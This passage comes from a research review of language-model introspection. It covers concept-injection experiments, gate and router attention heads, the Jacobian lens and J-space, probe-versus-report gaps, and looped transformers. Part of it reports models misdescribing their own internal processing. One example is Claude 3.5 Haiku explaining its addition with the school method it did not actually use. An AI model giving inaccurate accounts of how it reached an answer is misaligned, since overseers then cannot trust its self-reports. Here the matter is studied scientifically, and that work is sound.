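| None | −11.5 points |
| Preferred replies only | −13.5 |
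| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with about half the pairs reversed at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |

The comparison between better and worse replies appears to matter more than the replies themselves. The subject matter seems less important, since preference pairs about code alone gave +8.3 points and multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9.

These results fit the idea that preference training teaches a model to reliably answer "no" by default, and that an injection can then switch off that "no". If the base model has an untrained habit of saying "yes", we can't tell from its answers whether it lacks the signal or only a consistent way of reporting it. The researchers found no localised circuit in the base version of Gemma, which favours the view that it lacks the signal. But DPO on that base version produced at most +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for the released model, so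 something else in Google's training must contribute. How preference training builds the gates remains unknown.

### Finding one altered word among ten

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a task that separates noticing a change from locating it. They showed a model ten numbered words and either added a concept vector at one of them or did nothing. The model had to answer with the number of the changed word or "none". They compared its scores for these eleven answers at the first output token, so the model could not draw on its own earlier output, and no second model had to grade the reply.

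*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) and Hahami and colleagues found a confound in small models, a general push towards "yes". That push can't produce the right number.

| Model | Right position, with injection | "None", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

The figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words, such as digits, letters and shuffled labels. Random guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. Llama also named a position in 37% of the trials where nothing had happened, so its results are harder to interpret.

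The injections were very strong. If h is the activation and v is a concept vector of length 1, the altered activation is

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

with α set to 3 for Qwen, 6 for Llama and 5 for Gemma. The added vector was therefore three to six times as long as the activation itself, and it entered at layer 3 in Qwen and at layer 0 in the other two. Like Hahami and colleagues' early injections, this is close to replacing the word. As a check, Zou and colleagues did replace the word in the text, with no injection, and the models named its position at most 11% of the time. But a new word hardly stands out in a list of ten miscellaneous words, and the prompt asked about an added vector, not about an odd word.

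Zou and colleagues also limited their concepts to the 300 words in each model's English vocabulary whose vectors the model located most accurately. Qwen correctly located random vectors of the same length only 0.8% of the time, Llama 6.7% and Gemma 0%. They take these low rates as evidence against a generic anomaly detector.

The comparison is uneven because the random vectors were not selected for success. Concepts that passed a first round of selection but ranked lowest in the second had an accuracy of 1.7% in Qwen, hardly better than random vectors. Their accuracy was 21.0% in Llama and 18.3% in Gemma, so concept vectors do seem to have an advantage in those models.

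### Whether and where, layer by layer

Zou and colleagues looked at the activation of the last token in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They took only trials with an injection and split them by whether the model went on to name a position or say "none". They used half of the data to find the direction that best separated the two groups' averages, then measured how well it separated the groups in the other half. The groups started to separate at layer 17 in Qwen, 13 in Llama and 21 in Gemma.

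To find the layer at which the position became readable, the researchers sorted the activations at each layer into ten clusters without using labels, then matched the clusters to positions. In each model, the match improved sharply between two neighbouring layers, reaching its new level at layer 24 in Qwen, 17 in Llama and 29 in Gemma.

The two results measure different things. The first test shows when the model's eventual answer becomes predictable, not when the model detects a change. The second identifies the strongest grouping in the activations, and the position was already weakly readable one layer before the jump. The altered word also carries its position from the start, so the jump occurs when this information reaches the last token, much as the choice of an exam answer seems to arrive there from earlier in the prompt.

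### Gate heads and router heads

Activation patching gave stronger evidence about what each part does. Zou and colleagues trained a procedure to choose the 32 attention heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of each model's heads, that most affected the choice between a position and "none". They call these gate heads, which are different from the gate features in Gemma3-27B. In runs with an injection, they replaced the gate heads' outputs at the last token with those from a run without an injection.

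| Model | "None" with injection | "None" after resetting gate heads | "None" without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 87.8% |

Resetting a few dozen heads therefore made the models behave almost as if nothing had happened.

They then reset each head in turn and measured how often the model still named the right position. Resetting most heads made no difference. The largest drops came from one or two heads, which they call router heads, in the layer where the position became readable. After an injection, these heads drew more information from the token just after the altered word.

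To test whether the router heads' attention determined the answer, the researchers forced these heads to attend to the token after a different word. Qwen then named that word's position 63% of the time, Llama 70% and Gemma 36%. Gemma still named the original position 28% of the time, so other parts of its network must also carry the location.

### Gates from one run, routers from another

Zou and colleagues altered one word in each of two runs, for example word 3 in the first and word 8 in the second. In a third run with no alteration, they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from the first run and the router heads' outputs with those from the second, then recorded the answer. They did this for every pair of different positions.

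| Model | Position from the gate run | Position from the router run | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 38.0% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 37.8% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 40.1% | 39% |

The remaining answers named one of the eight other positions. When an answer named one of the two altered positions, it was nearly always the one from the router run. The gate heads' outputs came from an injection at a specific position, but that position had almost no influence on the answer.

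In the opposite test, a run with an injection received router outputs from an injected run but gate outputs from a run without an injection. The answer was "none" 76% of the time in Qwen, 54% in Llama and 74% in Gemma, roughly two to three times as often as in the unmodified run. So supplying a location was usually not enough to make a model report one.

The crossed experiment makes the two groups of heads disagree, and the answers show that each group has its own effect. Different onset layers alone could not have shown this. Knowing that word 8 changed means knowing that something changed, so a single signal that becomes clearer with depth could reveal whether something changed before it reveals where. The onset layers would then differ even though the network had only one process.

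The experiment doesn't prove that the order in depth is necessary, because the search partly built it in. Zou and colleagues looked for gate heads only in layers before the position became readable, so none could lie after the router heads. While choosing the heads for these patches, they also fixed the router heads' attention on the correct word, to find heads that affect whether the model reports a position rather than which position it reports. The experiment does show that some heads have largely separate effects. This result held under all six labelling schemes in all three models, though they chose the heads using only one scheme.

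### Why the alarm depends on the concept

The gate heads don't respond equally to all injections. An attention head decides how much to draw from a token by comparing a vector from that token, the key k, with a vector from the current token, the query q:

s = k·q / √d

where d is the length of these vectors. An injection changes k, and the effect on s depends both on the size of the change and on how well it lines up with q. Zou and colleagues compared the selected concepts with ones that the models located poorly. The main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the selected concepts, but its component along the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. As a result, the score at the token that mattered changed 1.8 to 5.3 times as much.

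This may partly explain why detection depended on a vector's direction as well as its length in the experiments on Claude and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

### Comparing the two circuits

| Model | Injection layer | Parts that control whether | Layer where the position becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 of 36 | Heads in layers 17–23 (depth 0.47–0.64) | 24 (0.67) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 32 | Heads in layers 13–16 (0.41–0.50) | 17 (0.53) |
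| Gemma-3-12B | 0 of 48 | Heads in layers 21–28 (0.44–0.58) | 29 (0.60) |
| Gemma3-27B | 37 of 62 | MLP features in layers 45–61 (0.73–0.98) | Not tested |

All four models answer no by default, and a group of components can restore that answer even while the injection continues. But the studies disagree about which components matter. In Gemma3-27B, removing whole attention layers barely changed detection, and no single head was critical.

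The tasks probably explain much of this difference. The Gemma3-27B study follows Lindsey's design, in which the injection continues through the question and the reply, so the last token carries the vector itself and an MLP there can respond to it directly. In the task with ten words, the vector is at an earlier token, and only attention can bring information about it to the end of the prompt. Zou and colleagues also did not study MLPs. Gate heads might pass their signal to gate features in later layers, but no one has looked for both in the same model.

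The order "whether before which" also means different things in the two studies. The patching results and the jump in readability both support it for position, within the limits of the search. The study of Gemma3-27B shows that detecting a concept and naming it are partly separable, but doesn't establish when the naming happens.

In another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, noticing and naming show no clear order. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to follow both signals through its 64 layers. After an injection in layers 21 to 42, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48, and the difference from runs without an injection was largest around layers 58 to 62. Information about which of nine concepts they had injected followed a similar path and peaked at layers 61 and 62. Both signals then weakened in the last few layers. They measured the two signals with different questions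 and did not test which layers cause the answers, so they could have missed a small difference in timing.

### From injected signals to natural ones

These circuits come from models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, each tested mostly at one injection layer and strength. Larger models may work differently. Gemma3-27B had no false alarms when the researchers numbered the trials in the prompt from 1 to 10, but with "Trial 30" it reliably claimed to detect apples although nobody had injected anything. A harmless detail of the prompt can apparently overcome the default "no".

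A larger uncertainty is whether the same components would help a model report a state that nobody has altered. Singh and colleagues found that models often confuse altered activations with unusual prompts, and neither circuit study tested whether the gates it identified respond differently to the two.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report numbers from their own processing, such as the activity of one neuron, and then replaced some of those numbers with other values. Models trained only on natural values reported natural values well but often missed the replacements, especially for neurons in late layers. These models had probably learned to estimate the number from something correlated with it. Models also trained on replaced values could report both.

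Even these models used overlapping but distinct attention heads for natural and replaced values. They often used more heads for natural values, while the heads for replaced values often attended to the relevant token only when someone had intervened. These models had special training, so the gate heads in ordinary models may not divide the same way. If they do, a circuit that researchers find by injecting vectors may mostly detect injections.

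## Which internal information can a model put into words?

Language models can put only part of their internal information into words. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the concepts the model is ready to name account for less than a tenth of the variation in its activations, and researchers can find few of them in the first third of its layers. The model uses much of the rest without being able to report it. Smaller models show a similar gap. In two 2026 studies, probes detected or located a change in a model's activations while the model's answers were no better than chance.

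### The Jacobian lens

A probe can find any property that a researcher has labelled, even one that would never appear in the model's output. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) to find only the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the words the model produces, immediately or later in the text.

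A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives how much one output number changes when one input number rises slightly. Here the inputs are the activation h(ℓ, t) at layer ℓ and token t, and the outputs are the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one, t′. The lens uses the average table:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers 1,000 passages of ordinary text, every token t in them, and every t′ from t onwards. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) converts it into the last layer's format, and the model's own output step then gives each token a score:

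JacobianLens(h(ℓ)) = W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))

Leaving out J(ℓ) would give the logit lens. The tuned lens tends to show the model's final answer rather than the steps that lead to it.

The averaging separates a model's general tendency to output a word from its output in one context. Suppose one direction raises the score for "bread" by 2 in each of 100 passages, while another raises it by 6 in one passage and has no effect in the others. The average effects are 2 and 0.06, so the lens associates only the first direction with "bread".

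The lens assigns each vocabulary token a vector at each layer, and researchers can use these vectors to edit activations as well as read them. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the activation's "spider" component with an "ant" component, the answer changed to "6". Similar edits redirected Sonnet 4.5's answer on 70% of 50 such prompts.

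The lens selects vectors for their effect on the model's words, so we would expect editing them to change those words. The spider example is more informative because editing the "spider" vector changed a different word, "8". The "spider" vector might still contain a little of "8", but then swapping "spider" and swapping "8" should work at the same layers. Swapping "spider", the intermediate concept, took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth.

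### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens reveals different things at different depths in Sonnet 4.5.

| Depth | What the lens shows |
|---|---|
| 0 to about 0.38 | Mostly noise |
| About 0.38 to 0.92 | Concepts that often persist over several tokens and may appear in neither the prompt nor the next word |
| About 0.92 to 1 | The next token |

The spelling experiments showed that probes can read details of the input in the early layers, such as how many times a letter occurs in a word, so the first band doesn't mean that these layers hold no information. They may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they may hold such information in a form that the lens can't read. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't tell which.

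In the middle band, general words often appeared at earlier layers than specific ones.

| What the model was doing | Words in the lens, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|
| Working out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence | "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven" |
| Silently counting the characters in a line of 40 | "lines", "sentence" and "length", then "forty" |
| Completing a prompt that leads through Mars to the answer "red" | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

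The early words mostly name the task, which the prompt had already supplied. The sequence looks like a progression from coarse to fine, but "arithmetic" is not a rough version of "seven". "Color" and "red" are a better example, since red is a color, but one example is little evidence, and "Mars" came between them.

A longer calculation suggests that the order depends on what the model needs next. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 has to find 21, then 42, then 49. In the lens, 21 ranked first at a depth of about 0.71, 42 about eight layers later on the study's 100-layer scale, and 49 only in the final layers. In activation patching, the same depths mattered for the answer. None of these numbers summarizes the others, so the sequence follows the steps of the arithmetic rather than moving from summary to detail.

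### How little of the activation it covers

Claude's vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so adding up enough token vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few token vectors, usually 25 or fewer, can produce when added with positive weights. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set closest to it.

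At a typical token in the middle band, about 25 token vectors were active beyond what random vectors would explain. Together they accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Similarly, excluding features that simply output the next word, only about 15% of a sparse autoencoder's features aligned with a few token vectors, even at the best layer. Many of the others tracked things like section headers or the first digit of a page range.

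To test whether this small part matters for reports, Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors with the method from Lindsey's concept injection experiments, then split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder. They asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with another item from the category, using one part of the vector at a time and scaling each edit to the same size.

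| What the researchers exchanged | Share of the concept vector's variance | New item among the five most likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Token vectors from the lens | Not applicable | 88% |
| J-space component | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | About 93% | 5% |

Even the remainder's small effect seemed to depend on the J-space. The effect fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant token vectors at their normal values, so that the concept could not re-enter the J-space at a later layer.

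Similarly, Claude often named the concept after injection of the J-space component but rarely after injection of the remainder, even at several times the strength. This experiment measured which concept Claude named, so it doesn't show whether the remainder could help the model notice that something had changed.

At least some of the wrong names that Claude gave by default in earlier experiments may come from concepts that the prompt itself activates. Without an injection, the most likely name after a claim of detection was "elephant", and the lens already showed "elephant" while Claude was reading the question.

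### What Claude loses without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active token vectors at every token, across bands of layers of varying width. They kept the vectors for any word Claude was about to say, so that the edit would affect its reasoning more than its output.

Claude could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and extract answers from a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider, fell almost to zero with the widest band. Its performance on translation, summarising, analogies and sonnet writing fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

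The tasks where performance fell most may just be harder. A comparison on school mathematics problems controls for difficulty because both conditions used the same problems. Claude's performance fell much less after the removal when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once. The researchers suggest that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them internally.

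### Using a fact without naming it

Removing many vectors at once could damage the model in several ways, so more targeted experiments show more clearly what the J-space does. Researchers showed Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" vector for the "French" one. Claude then said the text was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the text, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

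Claude also still noticed a French sentence in a Spanish passage after the edit had changed the label it could report for the passage to "French". This resembles the injection experiments, where detection was separate from identification. However, the study used only eight passages and edited only one label in the J-space.

Line length gave a similar result. Claude can continue a text with line breaks at roughly the right column, which requires some record of how many characters a line holds. During this task, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing any number in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared at many tokens, and the same edit changed Claude's answer from 46 to 65. Asking the question apparently put the count into a form that Claude could report.

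A label can also enter the J-space when the text lacks the property it names. The researchers showed Claude JavaScript code and told it to imagine that it was Python. The word "python" rose in the lens's ranking, but the reading of a probe for genuine Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly changed. In the reverse case, a past-tense sentence raised a tense probe's reading by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. A model's description of a text can therefore draw on a label that does not match the information the model uses to process the text.

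### A workspace like the brain's?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace in a theory of consciousness. In this theory, the brain's specialised processes mostly work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared store, the workspace, that many of them can use. "Global" here means widely available, which is not one of the senses in the earlier table. The detail "bread" could be global in this sense, so finding a workspace doesn't show that a network forms summaries first.

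Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the brain version of the theory, responded to the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They call the study a landmark because it offers a mechanistic, testable version of their theory. They find it most interesting that the J-space emerged from training without anyone designing it. They also see close parallels with the brain, such as limited capacity and the use of one representation for many purposes. In one test of such reuse, replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Edits like this worked on 42 of 48 trials with countries but on none of 48 with numbers.

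In the brain, a faint stimulus either enters awareness fully or fades away, a jump that global workspace theory calls ignition. Dehaene and Naccache objected that Anthropic's first draft did not show such a jump, and their criticisms led Anthropic to add experiments. In one, Gurnee and colleagues fed Claude blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

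This measurement did not use the Jacobian lens, so it also partly addresses the objection that the boundary between the first two bands might only reflect where the lens starts to work. It doesn't show that the early layers contain nothing reportable.

Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 concepts was a lot, since human working memory holds three or four items. Anthropic responded by giving Claude long lists of words. With unrelated words, only about six of the words Claude had read were active at any point, and only one or two at a single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 animal words were active once Claude had read the first few, including animals it had not read yet.

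That result bears on how a network can hold a coarse category. Claude seems to represent "animals" partly as many animal words at once, which reveal little about which animals are on the list. When the list switched to colours, the animal words disappeared from the readout within a few words. The readout therefore acts more like a summary of the current topic than a record of the details, although it consists of specific words.

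The commentators also suggested a test from psychology that pits deliberate control against a habitual response. Claude read a sentence that implied France, then was told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the earlier part of the middle band hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked to, but made it say "France" about five times as often when told to name a different country. Removing the vector from the later part made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The same concept seems to serve different purposes at different depths.

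Dehaene and Naccache distinguish the wide availability of information from self-monitoring, in which a system represents its own states and errors. The evidence for self-monitoring is thinner. When Claude was told not to think of a concept while copying a sentence, the concept nearly always appeared in its J-space anyway, and "damn" appeared there too on 82% of trials. "Damn" appeared on 30% of trials in the model before it was trained as an assistant, and never when Claude was allowed to think of the concept. The word could be a general signal that something had gone wrong, but Gurnee and colleagues caution that the instruction itself might cause it to appear.

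The commentators also list differences that the new experiments don't remove. A transformer has no loops within a single pass through its layers, it has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its weights. They expect critics to object that the findings don't bear on subjective experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black". It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without any sign of what has eight legs. The researchers can't interpret some readouts, and they don't know how information enters the J-space or how to predict which tasks will need the J-space. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model could not report the concept.

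### When probes succeed and reports fail

The Claude experiments mostly changed which concept a model reported. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked the simpler question of whether a model could tell that anything had changed. The study covered eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered a model's activations, for example by zeroing or rescaling them, while it worked on ordinary test questions, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. Each altered run had a matching unaltered run.

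The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher "something changed" score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. In 11,216 pairs of runs from the two models that Ferrara tested most, the reports scored 0.5007, and the data rule out an advantage of more than 0.0015. The other models had far fewer usable pairs, but a smaller set of tests that pooled all eight models also showed no sign of detection.

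In the smaller tests, Qwen2.5-7B always reported no change. Mistral-7B reported a change in 94.9% of altered runs, but also in 89.5% of unaltered ones. Neither model's answers were useful for telling whether Ferrara had altered a run.

Linear probes on the same two models did much better, identifying altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, where chance is 50%. Probes of certain later layers made no errors on the 48 test cases. Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen to report a particular kind of change, and it got all 200 test cases right, which shows that the test can detect correct reports. Ferrara concludes that the information is present in the model but doesn't reach its verbal output.

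The probes are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they look. They read an average over all the tokens in the prompt, but the model forms its answer at the last token, so the probes don't show that the information had reached that token. The other six models had no probes, so we know only that their reports failed.

Some disturbances may also affect what models report. One of the eight models, GLM-4-9B, reported a change in 4 of 88 unaltered runs and in 6 of 90 runs with Ferrara's targeted alteration, but in 38% of runs with a push in a random direction. Ferrara interprets such figures as a response to disturbance in general, and warns that comparing overall rates is less reliable than comparing matched pairs. Still, the figures suggest that the models' inability to notice changes is limited to particular alterations. The larger models that Lederman and Mahowald tested also reported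 concept injections much more often than they raised false alarms.

Qwen's confidence was another hint of an unspecific signal. Qwen always answered "no change", but its average confidence in that answer was 0.858 in unaltered runs and 0.620 in altered ones. Confidence alone separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647.

### Locating a change before the model can report it

Rubin and colleagues found a similar gap during the training of OLMo 3 32B. A probe could identify which of nine sentences they had altered while the model's own answers were still at chance. The released base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, so it had learned to report the location during ordinary pretraining.

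That success depended on altering the activations at layer 0. With an alteration of the same relative strength at layer 6, the released model was right only 37.7% of the time, while the probe still reached 83.1%. The probe was fitted on 288 labelled trials, whereas the model had no worked examples in its prompt, so part of the gap may reflect this difference in practice rather than a lack of access to the information.

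The probe's 37.2% accuracy in the untrained network also affects how to interpret the result. Rubin and colleagues investigated how a network with random weights could carry the location. They removed the instructions and the question, leaving only the numbered sentences and some neutral text after them. They then altered one sentence at layer 6 in three such networks, using a vector eight times as long as a typical activation.

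| Where the probe read the activation | After an alteration | Without an alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the list | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| After 256 more tokens | 21.5% | 10.9% |

Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. When the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the altered sentence, the trace disappeared. Attention with random weights had evidently spread enough of the disturbance for a probe to detect. Probes fitted on numbered sentences also fell to about chance on the same sentences without numbers, so the trace was not a general marker of location.

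A model may therefore need to learn little more than how to read a trace that the architecture spreads by itself to answer correctly about location. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success on this task doesn't imply that a model has broader access to its own computation. A failure is also weak evidence on its own, since moving the alteration by six layers more than halved the model's accuracy in their experiments.

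The J-space is one possible explanation for both gaps. A probe may easily extract information that isn't in a form the model can put into words. Neither Ferrara nor Rubin and colleagues tested this, but researchers could check whether the signals their probes use become visible in the Jacobian lens as a model's reports improve.

### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

A model can also be wrong about the steps it took. Dehaene and Naccache cite an example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the Anthropic study that found planning in rhyming poems. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

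Two parallel paths computed the sum. One estimated its size from approximate values, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that it ends in 5. Together they give the exact answer. For example, if the estimate is between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. It didn't mention the estimate or the separate path for the last digit. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding.

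The estimate is a coarse result and the last digit is a fine one, so Claude was describing coarse and fine steps. It got both the steps and their order wrong. It described a sequence that began with the last digits, but the network had worked on the size and the last digit in parallel. Asking a model whether it reached the rough answer first would therefore be a poor way to find out.

This is only one example from an older model, and Claude gave the explanation after the answer, when it was no longer doing the sum. But it fits the later finding that swapping number words in the J-space at normal strength never redirected Claude's answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that the lens's token vectors don't match. But the lens did show 21 and 42 in the longer calculation. A model may be able to name the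 result of each step even when it can't describe how it carried out the step.

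## Does the order of processing limit what a model can report about itself?

The order of processing can limit what a model reports about itself, because the model has little processing left to turn a result from its last few layers into words. Some evidence, mostly from models that researchers taught new preferences, suggests this happens. But no study has changed only the order, and models also misreport details they compute early. Training and prompting have improved reports, so much of the error isn't a fixed limit.

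### Four explanations for vague but correct reports

Models in the injection experiments often reported correctly that something had changed and then misnamed it. Four explanations could account for this.

| Explanation | Why the detail goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The network works out the detail too late to put it into words | Moving the detail to an earlier layer, or adding layers after it, should improve the report |
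| Format | The network holds the detail in a form that it can't turn into words | Converting the detail at the same layer should improve the report |
| Reporting path | Training never linked the detail to an answer, or taught the network to deny it | Practice or a new prompt should improve the report, even if the detail arises at the same layer |
| Default guesses | The network gives a likely answer that doesn't depend on the detail | Wrong answers should be alike whatever the true state is |

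More than one of these explanations may be true. Default guesses clearly occur, since "apple" made up three quarters of one model's wrong names. But they explain only which wrong answer a model gives, not why it missed the right one.

A model can also report correctly on itself by guessing, without any access to its own processing. In work by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues fitted simple classifiers using only the input words, and these matched or beat the models on labels based on the main direction in which the activations varied. A correct general report may therefore come from reading the text. Reading the text can't explain how models detect an injection, though, because an injection leaves the text unchanged.

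### What a late result can still reach

In a transformer, the activation at layer ℓ and token t depends only on the layer before it, at that token and earlier ones:

h(ℓ, t) = f(h(ℓ−1, 1), …, h(ℓ−1, t))

Here f is the computation at layer ℓ. In a network with N layers, a result that first appears at layer k can therefore affect only the N − k layers after k, at the same token and later ones.

Suppose a 32-layer network detects by layer 20 that something is unusual and identifies it as bread by layer 30. If turning either result into a word takes four more layers, the network can report that something is unusual but not that it is bread, because only two layers remain after layer 30.

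Processing more tokens doesn't remove this limit. At the next token, layer 31 can read what layer 30 computed at the previous one, but layer 10 can't. Extra tokens allow more parallel work, but they don't add sequential steps after layer 30.

Writing helps a model report details computed in late layers, because each word it outputs becomes an input and passes through every layer. If a 32-layer model writes "food", every layer can use that word when processing the next token. But a single token carries little information, and the model can write only what it can already express. Earlier layers can use a detail first computed at layer 30 only if some part of it reaches the output.

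The argument doesn't apply to details that arise early. Probes on the first layers of Qwen2.5-3B could read how many times a letter occurs in a word, yet the model almost always gave the same answer regardless of the count. Nearly all of the network's layers came after that point, so late arrival can't explain the error.

### Injecting a signal late

Hahami and colleagues argue that Llama 3.1 8B could locate vectors injected at early layers but not at late ones because late injections left too few layers to work out the location. They injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2, then used the logit lens to read the model's answer at each later layer. The answer was correct 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20, against 20% by chance.

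Attention responded to the disturbance much sooner. At layer 3, attention from all 32 heads increased most for the altered sentence. The model therefore seems to need many more layers to turn the signal into an answer, and an injection at layer 20 would not leave enough of them.

Hahami and colleagues add that the disturbance from an injected vector fades as it passes through the layers. This doesn't help explain why late injections fail, because a vector injected later has fewer layers in which to fade. They also used the same range of vector lengths at every layer. Activations usually grow longer with depth, so a vector of the same length probably disturbs later layers less.

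Rubin and colleagues avoided that problem by scaling each vector to the typical activation at its layer, though they caution that this doesn't guarantee equal disruption. Even so, OLMo 3 32B lost more than half of its accuracy when the injection moved from layer 0 to layer 6. A shortage of layers is unlikely to be the cause, since 57 remained after layer 6. Perhaps the layers that pick up this signal are at the very start.

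Results on naming also fit the order explanation poorly. If naming a concept takes more layers than noticing a change, late injections should harm naming more, but in Qwen3-235B and Gemma3-27B they harmed it less. This test is confounded, though, because late vectors push the output directly towards the concept's name.

### Moving late results into earlier layers

A more direct test is to insert a result from a late layer into an earlier one. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) did this for questions about the world, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer, a model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono.

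They located each step with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a different prompt that leads the model to describe what the activation represents. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the activation at the word "Imagine" first yielded the performer at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly. The activation at the end of the prompt first yielded the spouse at layer 13.5 on average.

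Biran and colleagues then looked at questions that the model got wrong although it could answer both halves separately. On these questions, the performer appeared at layer 11.9 on average. They suggest that the first step finished too late, and the remaining layers lacked the fact needed for the second. For example, early layers may hold facts about John Lennon that later layers lack.

To test this, they saved an activation from a late layer, reran the model on the same question and inserted the activation into an earlier layer at the same token. This method, called back-patching, corrected the answers to between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token.

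Those figures are upper limits. A question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a network with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. Some successes may have come from disrupting a wrong answer so that the right one happened to replace it. The experiment supports the idea that a network can compute results too late to use them, but it tested factual recall and didn't ask the models about their own processing.

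### Networks that repeat their layers

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times before it produces a word, so a late result from one loop enters the early layers of the next. This is a built-in form of back-patching. If having too few layers limits what a model can report about itself, looping should help.

Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, tested this with Ouro, a family of small looped models with 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters. They asked the models to judge whether an answer was safe or a mathematical solution was correct, and fitted linear probes to make the same judgements from the activations. As the number of loops rose from one to eight, the models' own judgements generally improved and the gap between them and the probes narrowed. But the gap narrowed partly because the probes slowly got worse, as they could read less information from the activations.

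They also repeated Lindsey's injection test with 50 concepts, injecting the vector during one loop at a time. The order explanation predicts the best reports for early injections, because these leave the most processing afterwards. Instead, models noticed injections more often when they came closer to the final loop, and named the concept more accurately only when it was injected in the final loop.

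This isn't a clean refutation, because a vector may not carry over from one loop to the next. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". Ouro represented "Italy" in two successive loops, but the lens could not carry the concept from one to the other. Ouro's developers had trained every loop to end in a prediction of the next word. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop turns its results into a word-like form, and the next loop rebuilds the concepts from it. An edit to the concepts had its full effect only if it continued through all the remaining loops.

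Huginn, another looped model, repeats a block of four layers and carries concepts across repetitions more continuously. Its developers trained only the final output. Editing concepts that Huginn had computed itself changed its words 98% of the time, but it named an injected concept in none of 97 trials, whereas Ouro named some.

Wang and Reid link this difference to the training of Ouro's intermediate loops. If they are right, a model's ability to report an injected concept depends more on what training connects to words than on how much processing remains. However, the comparison involves only two looped models, which also differ in design and size.

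### What people report after a brief glance

A human comparison is reverse hierarchy theory, in which people notice the gist first and reach the details through feedback to lower areas of the brain.

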